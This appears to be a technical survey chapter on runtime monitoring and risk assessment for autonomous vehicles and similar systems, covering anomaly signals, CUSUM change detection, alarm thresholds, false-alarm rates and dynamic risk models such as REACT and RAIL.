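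Disagreement is a useful signal because it requires no definition of normal and no examples of failure. However, it can be detected only after the slower source has finished, and running several models at once takes more hardware. It also cannot reveal errors that the sources share. Such errors are hard to avoid in computer vision because, as Dario and colleagues note, there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The second source is therefore often another network trained on similar images.

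### Physical and business rules

Some rules must hold whatever the model computes. A pedestrian cannot move 40 metres in a tenth of a second, and a trading program must not exceed its position limit. Engineers can write such rules without training data, and a monitor can check them almost instantly, which makes them a useful addition to a learned model.

Rules miss errors that produce plausible values. Hodge and colleagues mention a program that expects the air temperature in Celsius and receives it in Fahrenheit. A rule that the temperature must be below 60 °C would expose the mistake on a 95 °F day but not on a 50 °F day. Similarly, a limit of $10,000 per payment stops one fraudulent transfer of $50,000 but not ten of $5,000, unless another rule limits the total.

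### The safety property itself

Lin and colleagues monitor the thing that engineers ultimately care about, which in their experiments is the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle. A network takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five. From these the monitor computes the predicted clearance,

$$\hat\rho_t=\min_{\text{next 5 steps}}\ \min_i\, d_i - c,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$ and $c$ is the required minimum distance. A negative value means that the car is about to come too close.

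Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever $\hat\rho_t$ is below a safety margin $C_t$. It sets the margin by comparing its past predictions with what then happened, a method called adaptive conformal prediction. The target is for the prediction to overstate the true clearance by more than $C_t$ in only 10% of steps. The margin widens when this happens more often and narrows when it happens less often. In the long run, the average approaches 10% whatever the conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular moment, so a run of misses can still occur at the start of a new situation.

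Wide margins cause false alarms, so the monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly and trains more predictors on them. It then uses whichever predictor best fits the current conditions.

Lin and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, a model racing car drove round a corridor 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser readings, some of which they removed or distorted. In the other, a car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track encountered up to five others. The table compares the full design with a monitor that uses only the prediction. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The longest possible warning was five steps.

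| Condition | Recall | Precision | Average warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 48% → 94% | 100% → 76% | 2.9 → 4.8 |
| Strongest laser noise | 79% → 98% | 97% → 79% | 4.0 → 4.9 |
| Up to five other vehicles | 82% → 98% | 71% → 59% | 4.2 → 4.9 |

The full monitor missed few violations and usually gave almost the longest possible warning, but about four in ten of its alarms on the crowded track were false. With five readings missing, most of the improvement came from the additional predictors, since the adaptive margin alone had a recall of only 56%. The car would not have had those predictors when the fault first occurred, because the monitor has to collect bad predictions before it can learn from them.

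The results also depend on the monitor having the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, which it rarely would on a road. Lin and colleagues gave the monitor these positions and let missing and noisy readings affect only the controller. In a real car, a neural network usually estimates the positions of other road users. If it misses a pedestrian, the predicted clearance stays large and the monitor raises no alarm. Monitoring the safety property avoids confusing unfamiliar situations with dangerous ones, but it still needs a separate defence against perception errors.

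### Fast computation and fast detection

A monitor that computes its signal in milliseconds can still take more than a second to recognise a hazard. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Every Millisecond Counts*, define response time as the delay before the anomaly score crosses the threshold plus the time needed to compute the score. They tried to shorten it by combining an ordinary camera with an event camera, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen, without waiting for the next full image.

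One network extracts the appearance of objects from the images. A second processes the events as they arrive, reusing features from the image network, so it can update its representation of a moving object between images. A third component tracks each object over time and accumulates evidence that its movement is abnormal, and an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most suspicious objects.

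Xiao and colleagues tested the system on two collections of dashcam videos, ROL and DoTA. It scored 0.879 on ROL and 0.896 on DoTA at telling risky road users from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It processed 579 images a second. Its average response time was 1.17 seconds on ROL and 1.21 seconds on DoTA, while the quickest of the eleven other methods in the main comparison took 1.88 and 1.79 seconds. Another comparison in the paper gives the system's response time on ROL as 2.35 seconds, and the paper does not explain the difference.

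Computation thus accounts for well under 1% of the response time, and the rest is spent waiting for the hazard to become recognisable. Another system in the tests processed 1,655 images a second, nearly three times as many, but needed 3.36 seconds to respond on ROL. The event data helped with recognition, as removing it cut the average warning before an accident on ROL from 2.80 to 1.96 seconds.

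In the earlier braking example, the car had 0.7 seconds for detection at 18 m/s and 1.45 seconds at 15 m/s. An average response of 1.17 seconds would therefore be fast enough at 15 m/s but too slow at 18 m/s. This comparison is rough because response times in the datasets start when a road user becomes risky, which may be before a collision is close.

The event data also came from software that converts ordinary video. The software can compute changes between two images only once the second image exists, so the tests cannot measure how much time a real event camera would save. A real camera would add a delay of about 6 milliseconds, which is small compared with the possible gain.

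### Matching signals to hazards

Engineers can choose monitors by starting from the hazards instead of the available methods. They list each hazard with its detection budget, then write down the signal that would reveal it and check whether the signal would change in time. For a made-up driverless taxi that steers by camera, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Signal | Shared with the driving model |
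|---|---|---|
| Rain above the approved limit | Rain sensor | Nothing |
| Dirty camera lens | Sharpness of the image | Camera |
| Unknown object in the lane | Distance from training images in feature space | Camera, training data, features |
| Pedestrian whom the model overlooks | Laser scanner reports an obstacle where the model reports none | Little |
| Lane closed since the last map update | None | – |

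The taxi has no signal for detecting the closed lane. The operator could add one, such as a feed of road closures, or keep the taxi away from roads where closures are common. A hazard also needs one of these measures if its signal arrives too late for the taxi to respond.

The right-hand column matters because a shared cause can disable the model and its monitor together. If each misses one pedestrian in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each one's misses come from something that affects both, such as glare on a shared camera, both miss the same pedestrian at least once in 200 cases, or at least 50 times as often.

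A monitor can depend on the same components or data as the model it checks, and this can be hard to spot. The system of Xiao and colleagues uses two kinds of camera data, but its anomaly score depends on first detecting the objects. In one failure case, the detector missed a small, blurred vehicle until it was very close, and the anomaly score stayed low until then. Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors built into the model, which are efficient but tied to its performance, from separate ones wrapped around it. Even a separate monitor can miss the same anomalies as the model if both were trained on the same images. If those images include no overturned lorries, the model may fail to recognise one, and the monitor may have no feature that sets it apart.

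Engineers can look for shared causes by damaging one input at a time, as Dario and colleagues did with their images, and counting how often the model fails without an alarm. In the taxi example, detecting the unknown object requires a second signal that doesn't depend on the camera, which the laser scanner could provide. Each added monitor also produces its own false alarms, so Hodge and colleagues recommend giving every detector a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

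## Setting the alarm threshold

Once engineers have chosen a signal, they must decide how far it has to move before the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a noisy signal whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too little to see on a plot. With the threshold at 2, the detector raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but also caused a false alarm at reading 112.

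False alarms can also cause harm, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it made its test cars delay emergency braking for a second. A monitor can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards only by extracting more evidence from its readings.

### Adding up the evidence

Shewhart's factory chart treats each reading separately, so it can be very slow to reveal a small change. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a rule that accumulates evidence across readings.

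Suppose the readings follow a probability density $f_0$ while all is well and $f_1$ after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading $x$ is

$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

The log-likelihood ratio $\ell$ of a reading is positive if the reading is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. The probabilities of independent readings multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add. The total evidence that a change began at reading $k$ is therefore the sum of $\ell$ from reading $k$ to the present.

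Nobody knows $k$, so CUSUM uses the starting point that gives the largest sum. The monitor can find it without a search. If the running sum falls below zero, the readings in it count against a change, and a sum that starts afresh will be larger. The monitor therefore resets to zero and carries on:

$$W_n=\max\bigl(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\bigr),\qquad W_0=0.$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. It has to store only one number, so the computation takes almost no time.

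If an anomaly score follows a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and a hazard raises the average by $\mu$, the log-likelihood ratio for a reading $x$ is $\ell(x)=\mu x-\mu^2/2$, or $x-0.5$ when $\mu=1$. In the made-up readings below, the hazard begins at the fourth reading and the threshold is 3.

| Reading | Score $x$ | Evidence $x-0.5$ | Running sum $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
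| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 (alarm) |

None of the six scores is unusual by itself. A score of 2.1 or more occurs about once in 56 normal readings, or every few seconds at ten readings a second.

### From the false-alarm interval to the delay

The threshold $b$ determines how often false alarms occur. If nothing has changed, the evidence counted from any given reading has a chance of at most $e^{-b}$ of ever reaching $b$. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the resulting guarantee that false alarms come on average at least $e^b$ readings apart. An engineer who wants an average interval of at least $\gamma$ readings can therefore set $b=\ln\gamma$.

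After a change, the running sum climbs towards the threshold at a speed that depends on how much the two distributions differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures this difference as the average evidence that one reading supplies once the change has happened, or the average of $\ell(x)$ over readings from $f_1$. If the distributions are identical, $D$ is zero and no number of readings will reveal the change. For the normal score, $D=\mu^2/2$. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives

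$$\text{average delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}\ \text{readings}.$$

Halme and Koivunen explain that this is also close to the best any detector can do when false alarms are rare, measured by the average delay for the least favourable time of onset. The readings can be of any kind. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to text from a language model, where each token (a word or part of one) is a reading and the delay is the number of tokens between the start of a fabrication and the alarm.

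Suppose the monitor takes a reading ten times a second and the operator accepts one false alarm an hour, or one in 36,000 readings. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average detection delay is $\ln(36{,}000)/0.5\approx 21$ readings, or 2.1 seconds, which is three times the 0.7 seconds the braking car had.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Evidence per reading | Delay at one false alarm an hour | Delay at one per 1,000 hours |
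|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8.4 s | 13.9 s |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
| 1.73 | 1.5 | 0.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 2.23 | 2.5 | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |

The hazard would have to shift the score by about 1.7 standard deviations for the average alarm to meet the deadline. Loosening the threshold shortens the delay much less than strengthening the signal does, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval but falls with the square of the shift. At a shift of one standard deviation, accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by less than half a second, while doubling the shift cuts it to a quarter. An operator who changed only the threshold would have to accept several false alarms a minute to bring the delay at that shift down to 0.7 seconds.

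Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one an hour to one per 1,000 hours adds 1.4 seconds at a shift of one, and a large fleet needs something like the lower rate. If all 4,488 of Waymo's cars were on the road, one false alarm per car per hour would mean about 75 a minute across the fleet, while one per 1,000 hours would mean four or five an hour.

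The setting $b=\ln\gamma$ is safe, but engineers can often use a somewhat lower threshold. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) reports simulations in which a threshold of 4.39 gave an average of 500 readings between false alarms at a shift of one, although $\ln 500$ is 6.2. By the more accurate approximation in Noonan's survey, a threshold of about 8.6 would give one false alarm an hour, compared with 10.5 under the simple rule. The average delay would then be about 1.8 seconds, still more than twice the car's budget.

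CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than a limit on single readings. A single-reading limit would have to be set at 4.03 standard deviations to average one false alarm an hour. After a shift of one standard deviation, about one reading in 820 would exceed that limit, so at ten readings a second the average delay would be 82 seconds.

### Why faster sampling may not help

Reading the score more often looks like an easy remedy. If the monitor took 100 independent readings a second, it would need about 0.26 seconds to collect the 26 or so required to detect a shift of one.

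Successive camera frames are not independent, however, since glare that distorts one probably distorts the next. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the delay formula can still hold for dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio settles down to a constant, which then takes the place of $D$. If the noise in neighbouring readings has a correlation of $r$ that fades steadily with distance in time, the constant for a shift of $\mu$ is

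$$D_r=\frac{\mu^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

With a correlation of $r=0.5$ between neighbouring readings, each reading supplies a third as much evidence as an independent one, so the 2.1 seconds become 6.3. Doubling the sampling rate to 20 readings a second raises the correlation to 0.71. The monitor then has twice as many readings, but each supplies about half as much evidence, so the evidence per second grows by only 3%. No sampling rate could increase it by more than 4%.

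Adding a second sensor can help more than reading the first one faster. If the two sensors' noise is independent and the hazard shifts both scores equally, the evidence per reading doubles, so the delay halves.

Correlation between frames also makes false alarms more frequent than the designers intended, because a monitor that treats frames as independent counts one patch of glare as many separate pieces of evidence. Raising the threshold to compensate delays the true alarms. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) found in experiments that CUSUM had difficulty detecting a shift when neighbouring readings were positively correlated. The hazard may change the correlation as well as the average. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) showed that a change is hardest to detect when the correlation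 after it takes one particular value, so engineers should test a range of values instead of only the one they measured in normal operation.

### When a late alarm is worthless

Average delay is a sensible target if each second of delay does about the same harm, as with the faulty trading program that loses $20,000 a second. It is the wrong target if the alarm must meet a deadline. Suppose one monitor always takes 0.8 seconds, and another takes 0.3 seconds in 80% of cases and five seconds in the rest. If an alarm must come within 0.7 seconds to prevent a collision, the second monitor prevents 80% of collisions and the first prevents none, even though the first has the shorter average delay (0.8 seconds against 1.24).

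Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, therefore recommend maximising the probability of an alarm within the permitted time. They also object to using the false-alarm interval as the only limit on false alarms, since it too is an average. A monitor that stayed silent for its first hour and then raised an alarm within seconds would have an interval of more than an hour, yet anyone using it just after that hour would almost certainly get a false alarm. They would limit the probability of a false alarm in any period of a given length, assuming none has occurred earlier. For CUSUM the two limits are nearly equivalent, because its false alarms occur roughly at random. If it raised one false alarm an hour on average, about 28% of 20-minute trips would include at least one.

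For fixed windows, Bojdecki proposed in 1979 to maximise the probability that the alarm falls within a set distance of the change, and solved the problem for a distance of zero. He set no separate limit on false alarms. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, added a minimum interval between false alarms and proved that Shewhart's limit on single readings is the best rule if only an alarm on the first reading after the change counts. Earlier readings do not help in that case, because they all come from before the change. With a shift of one and one false alarm an hour, even this rule catches the change on the first reading only about once in 820 cases.

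A car's satellite navigation receiver can report a wrong position when signals bounce off buildings, and it must warn the user within a fixed time to alert. In *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017) set this time at six seconds, with one reading a second, and counted any later alarm as a miss. Their method raised an alarm when the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of only the last six readings crossed a threshold. In a million simulated runs for each of three measures of signal quality, this moving sum missed fewer changes than CUSUM or the single-reading limit at the same probability of false alarm.

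The moving sum also comes with simple guarantees. For a window of $m$ readings, the probability of a miss is at most the probability that $m$ readings taken after the change add up to less than the threshold. For the braking car, $m$ is 7. If the threshold is high enough that a normal sum exceeds it once in 36,000 times, false alarms are on average at least an hour apart, and

$$P(\text{alarm in time})\ \ge\ \Phi\bigl(\sqrt{7}\,\mu-4.03\bigr),$$

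where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Average delay of CUSUM | Alarm within 0.7 s, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 s | 8% |
| 1.73 | 0.7 s | 71% |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 90% |
| 2.4 | 0.4 s | 99% |

A shift of 1.73 is enough for CUSUM to meet the deadline on average, but at that shift the moving sum's guaranteed chance of raising an alarm in time is only 71%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a shift of 2.4.

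In Egea-Roca and colleagues' approach, the receiver checks whether the guaranteed miss probability is within the required limit. If it isn't, the integrity check counts as unavailable. A car could apply the same test and slow down if the limit is exceeded. In the braking example, the detection budget at 15 m/s was 1.45 seconds, enough for 14 readings, which would raise the guaranteed detection probability at a shift of 1.73 from 71% to 99%.

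### The exact solution for short windows

Egea-Roca and colleagues did not prove that the moving sum is the best rule in general. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, found the exact optimal rule for a window of any fixed length. They require the false-alarm interval to stay above a chosen minimum and maximise the average probability of success, which is the chance that a monitor still running when a change begins at a random moment will raise an alarm within the next $\xi$ readings.

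Their statistic uses the likelihood ratios themselves, $L_t=f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)$, without the logarithm:

$$W_t=L_t+L_tL_{t-1}+\dots+L_tL_{t-1}\cdots L_{t-\xi+1}.$$

Each term measures the evidence that the change began at a particular one of the last $\xi$ readings. The rule leaves out earlier starting points because an alarm for them would already be too late. It adds the terms, rather than taking the largest as CUSUM does, because an alarm now succeeds if the change began at any of those readings.

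The threshold for this sum varies with the last $\xi-1$ likelihood ratios. A strong reading favours raising the alarm at once, but it also counts towards the next sum, so waiting for one more reading has some value, which the optimal threshold takes into account. With $\xi=1$, the threshold is constant and the rule reduces to Shewhart's.

Tajer and Heydari tested a window of two readings on a normally distributed score with a shift of one, with false alarms about 100 readings apart. At the worst of five onset times, their rule raised an alarm within the window in 19.2% of cases, compared with 17.6% for the single-reading limit and 9.9% for CUSUM. CUSUM can therefore perform poorly when the window is short. With a signal this weak, even the best rule would have less than a one-in-five chance of raising an alarm within 0.2 seconds at ten readings a second, while producing a false alarm about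 every ten seconds.

The proof assumes that engineers know both distributions exactly, that readings are independent, and that the change lasts at least as long as the window. If engineers estimate the distributions from data, the exact guarantee generally fails unless they account for the uncertainty in the estimates. For windows of two or more readings, the rule is optimal for the average moment of onset, but Tajer and Heydari do not claim it is optimal for the worst one.

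Computing the variable threshold is practical for a window of two readings and perhaps three. For the braking car's seven, a table with 100 values for each of the last six likelihood ratios would have a trillion entries. A constant threshold avoids this and may lower the success rate only slightly. In a test with a window of three readings and a different kind of signal, it succeeded in 68.7% of cases, compared with 73.4% for the optimal rule. Tajer and Heydari also prove that the constant threshold succeeds almost every time if the false-alarm interval and the window both grow and the window stays longer than $\ln\gamma/D$, the expression from the delay formula, by a fixed proportion. To meet that last condition at a shift of one, the braking car would need a window of more than 21 readings, but it has seven.

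### Setting a threshold from data

All these calculations need $f_0$ and $f_1$. Engineers can estimate $f_0$ from normal operation, but they may have few or no examples of the hazard from which to estimate $f_1$. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) gives a method for unknown distributions that compares the average before every possible change point with the average after it. The paper measures latency as the delay that the monitor exceeds only with a small chosen probability, which is closer to what a deadline requires than the average delay.

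The formula guarantees a latency of at most about 1,190 readings, or two minutes, for a shift of one standard deviation, ten readings a second and a 10% chance of any false alarm in an hour of operation. It also requires two minutes of normal readings before the change. Real delays may be much shorter, but an engineer with a deadline of 0.7 seconds could not rely on the guarantee.

Most engineers set the threshold from recordings of normal runs, and they need many hours of recordings to confirm that false alarms are rare. To be 95% confident that false alarms are at least 1,000 hours apart on average, a team would need about 3,000 hours of normal driving with no false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tests monitors for robots, reports that five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate.

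The study also shows that when the monitor keeps adjusting its threshold in service, its performance depends on which runs it uses for the updates. When it used only successful runs, it raised false alarms on 8.2% of successes and flagged 94% of failures. When it updated the threshold after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failures, presumably because the high scores from failed runs had raised the threshold. Even with updates from successful runs only, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% under compound drift, when failures became frequent.

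Normal behaviour can also vary within a single drive. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies CUSUM to a car's errors in predicting how other road users will move. It estimates which of several modes the errors are in and gives each mode its own threshold. This produced shorter detection delays than a single threshold, at the same or a lower false-alarm rate.

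### How many alarms are real

When a monitor looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a monitor flags 90% of frauds and 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

If the monitor flagged every fraud, the share of alarms that are real would rise only slightly, to 9%. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.09% would raise that share to 50%.

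Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the bank responds to an alarm. If an analyst can check each alarm for $5 and a missed fraud costs $200, the checks cost $5,445 and save $18,000. If the bank instead refuses every flagged payment automatically, and each refused honest customer costs it $20 in lost business, it loses $19,980 to save the same $18,000.

More evidence can filter out false alarms if there is time to collect it. A second, independent check with the same error rates would still flag 81 of the 90 frauds but only about 10 of the 999 honest payments, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. A bank that holds payments has time for the second check, but the braking car usually has to act on the first alarm. If the type of hazard its monitor detects occurs once in 1,000 hours and false alarms occur once an hour, about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so the car's first response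 has to be acceptable even when it is repeated for 999 false alarms.

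## Keeping a current estimate of the risk

The right response to an alarm depends on the situation. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) point out in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* that an attack on a vehicle's satellite positioning carries a different risk in a parking lot than on a highway. With payments, the amount matters. If an alarm means a 2% chance of fraud, the expected loss is $1 on a $50 payment and $100 on a $5,000 payment, so a check that costs $5 is worth making only on the larger one.

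Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. For a decision during operation, both must reflect the present situation and the responses still available:

$$R(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid \text{evidence, situation, } a)\times S(h).$$

Here $a$ is a possible response, $h$ a possible harm and $S(h)$ its severity. The best response has the lowest total of remaining risk and cost. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into dynamic risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous the situation is, and dynamic capability assessment, which tracks what the system can still do about it.

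### When a small probability justifies a stop

Suppose danger is present in one of every 10,000 comparable moments, and a monitor reports evidence that is 200 times likelier under danger than without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 200\approx\frac{1}{50}.$$

The probability of danger is now about 2%. Let $H$ be the cost of the harm and $K$ the cost of an unnecessary stop. If stopping would prevent the harm, it pays when $pH>(1-p)K$, which means

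$$p>\frac{K}{H+K}.$$

If the harm costs 1,000 times as much as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. At 2% it should clearly stop, although 49 of 50 such stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A wrong prior or severity can reverse the decision:

| Prior chance of danger | Chance after the evidence | Harm relative to a stop | Stop above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
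| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1,000 times | 0.1% | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1,000 times | 0.1% | Continue |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 20 times | 4.8% | Continue |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 10,000 times | 0.01% | Stop |

The rule amounts to multiplying the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the ratio $H/K$, and stopping if the product exceeds one. In the first row the product is 20, so any one of the three numbers could be nearly 20 times too high without changing the decision. But the errors multiply, so if all three were three times too high, the true product would be below one.

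The threshold also depends on how much harm the response would prevent. If braking now would prevent only half of the expected harm, the threshold rises to about 0.2%. If it would prevent none, there is no reason to brake, however likely the danger is. $K$ also has to include any risk that the car will be hit from behind when it stops.

### From an average to the present situation

Before release, engineers estimate how often a hazardous situation will arise and how often the system will fail in it. The result is an average over many trips. Suppose it rains for 10% of driving time, and emergency braking fails in 1% of dry cases and 10% of wet ones. The average failure rate is 1.9%, which is nearly twice the true rate on a dry road and less than a fifth of the rate in the rain. Engineers can assume the worst case instead, but Schneider and colleagues note that the system may then stop when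 it could safely have continued.

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used a bow-tie diagram to turn a design-time risk assessment into one that is updated while the system runs. The diagram places threats on the left, loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right, with safety barriers in between. For a simulated car, the threats were pedestrians and other vehicles, and loss of control meant approaching one of them at an unsafe speed. The main neural network was the barrier before loss of control, and automatic emergency braking was the barrier after it.

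The method has four steps:

1. Engineers run simulations in which only one threat can occur, and count how often each barrier fails under each condition, such as a blurred camera or heavy rain.
2. During the drive, monitors report the present conditions.
3. The software looks up each barrier's failure probability under those conditions and multiplies it by the rate at which threats arrive.
4. It converts the resulting collision rate $\lambda$ into the probability of at least one collision in time $t$, which is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$.

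As a made-up example, suppose a car meets two threats a minute, the network fails to handle 5% of them, and emergency braking fails in 10% of those cases. The collision rate is $2\times0.05\times0.1=0.01$ a minute. If the radar breaks, emergency braking stops working and the rate rises to 0.1, even though nothing on the road has changed. Hartsell and colleagues also simulated an underwater robot. When a thruster lost power, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the robot redistributed the work among its thrusters.

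In 608 simulated car scenes, the live estimate predicted the number of collisions better than a fixed rate, even though Hartsell and colleagues had set the fixed rate to the true average in hindsight. For a typical scene, the live estimate gave the observed outcome a probability only about 5% higher than the fixed rate did. It also tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision a minute, and it never updated severity. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. That increase alone is more than a quarter of the braking car's 0.7-second detection budget.

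### Bayesian networks for vehicles

Many hazards are too tangled for a bow-tie diagram, which shows only simple chains of events. A Bayesian network can represent several interacting causes. Each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the weather or a neighbouring driver's intention, and each arrow means that the probabilities at one node depend on the value of another. The probability of any full combination of values is

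$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i).$$

When a sensor reports a value, the software sets the corresponding node to that value and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the other nodes. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram at each time step and links each copy to the next, so earlier evidence still affects the current estimate.

Much of the network can come from existing safety work. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) built one for the object detector of a self-parking car. They started from the existing hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace failures back to their causes, and added live observations of the surroundings. The network produces an expected performance and a variance, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

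Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, applied the method to cars that cut in from the next lane. Ten times a second, their network uses the other car's sideways speed and distance to estimate whether it is changing lanes. Sideways speed contributes a factor of 0.06 if the car is holding its position in the lane and 0.84 if it is drifting at 0.5 m/s. The network then checks the gap to the side and whether the time to collision exceeds a critical value. If the situation is unsafe, it computes the braking needed.

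In simulated cut-ins at 70 to 130 km/h, the car crashed in 9.2% of cases with the network and 25.3% with the human-driver model that the network extended. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of fixed distance rules, had a crash rate of 10.6% and did better than the network at low speeds (5.5% against 6.8%). The cases covered a grid of speeds and distances, so the percentages are not crash rates for real traffic. Much of the network's output is less probabilistic than it looks, because Talluri and colleagues fitted the lane-change curve to a single pair of speeds and the two safety checks give only yes-or-no answers.

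### REACT and the risk from an attack

In 2024, Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues published *REACT*, a system that chooses a vehicle's response to a cyberattack. They adapted an existing design-time method, which scored an attack's impact on safety ($S$), finances ($F$), operation ($O$) and privacy ($P$), and added a score $E$ for the current environment:

$$I=w_SS+w_FF+w_OO+w_PP+w_EE.$$

Each score is 0, 1, 10 or 100, and the $w$ terms are adjustable weights. In the prototype, $E$ depends only on speed. It is 0 below 30 km/h and 100 from 75 km/h upwards.

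After an intrusion detector reports an attack, REACT lists the possible responses, such as restarting a component or entering a safe mode. Each has a benefit score and a loss score, which reflects lost availability and performance. The best of three selection methods picks the response with the greatest benefit among those whose loss score is below the attack's impact. If that response isn't currently possible, REACT tries the next one. If the detector still reports the attack after a response, REACT lowers that response's benefit score. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the slowest selection method took 30 milliseconds on average.

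The added environment score made little difference in the tests. For a manipulated front camera, the impact was 200 at a standstill, 210 at 50 km/h and 300 at 100 km/h, but REACT chose the same response at all three speeds. The fixed scores outweighed the speed score. Since the prototype's weights were all one or zero, a severe privacy breach could count as much as a severe injury.

REACT also assumes that the intrusion detector is always right. In the decision rule above, this means setting the probability of danger to 100% after every alarm. If only one alarm in 50 were real, REACT would respond just as strongly to the 49 false ones.

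### A risk score with a human in the loop

In January 2026, Wasif, Moore and colleagues presented a system called RAIL in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*. It combines three cues, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- *Steering mismatch* is the difference between the curve that the car planned and the curve that it drove.
- *Time to collision* turns the distance to the most threatening object and the closing speed into a score that approaches 1 as contact nears.
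- *Sensor shift* is the Mahalanobis distance of the current laser readings from normal ones.

The combined score is

$$\text{score}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-w_ir_i),$$

where $r_i$ is a cue and the weights $w_i$ are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Above 0.3, RAIL selects a protective action, such as a speed cap, and blends it with the driving model's command. A person can take over at any time. RAIL learns which protective action suits which cues, and its training concentrates on takeovers and high-risk moments.

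The formula lets several weak cues trigger protection together. Three cues at 0.4 give a score of 0.35, which is enough. The sensor-shift cue at its maximum gives only 0.30, so it triggers protection only if another cue is at least slightly raised. With all three cues at their maximum, the score is 0.71, so it is not the probability of a collision and the decision rule above cannot use it directly.

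Wasif and colleagues trained RAIL in the MetaDrive driving simulator and compared it with HAIM, an earlier system that also learns from human takeovers. In ordinary driving the two were almost equal, with 85% of trips successful and about 0.75 collisions or lane departures per trip, compared with 0.03 for a human expert. RAIL did better than HAIM under two attacks, one that altered the steering or acceleration commands and one that added a phantom obstacle to the laser readings.

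| Attack | Measure | HAIM | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered commands | Successful trips | 62% | 68% |
| | Trips with a human takeover | 74% | 37% |
| | Attacks ending in a crash or off the road | 65% | 34% |
| Phantom obstacle | Successful trips | 77% | 80% |
| | Trips with a human takeover | 17% | 3% |
| | Attacks ending in a crash or off the road | 20% | 11% |

HAIM's success and crash figures under altered commands add up to 127%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of trips, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The fall in takeovers is still large enough to matter, because each takeover depends on a person reacting in time.

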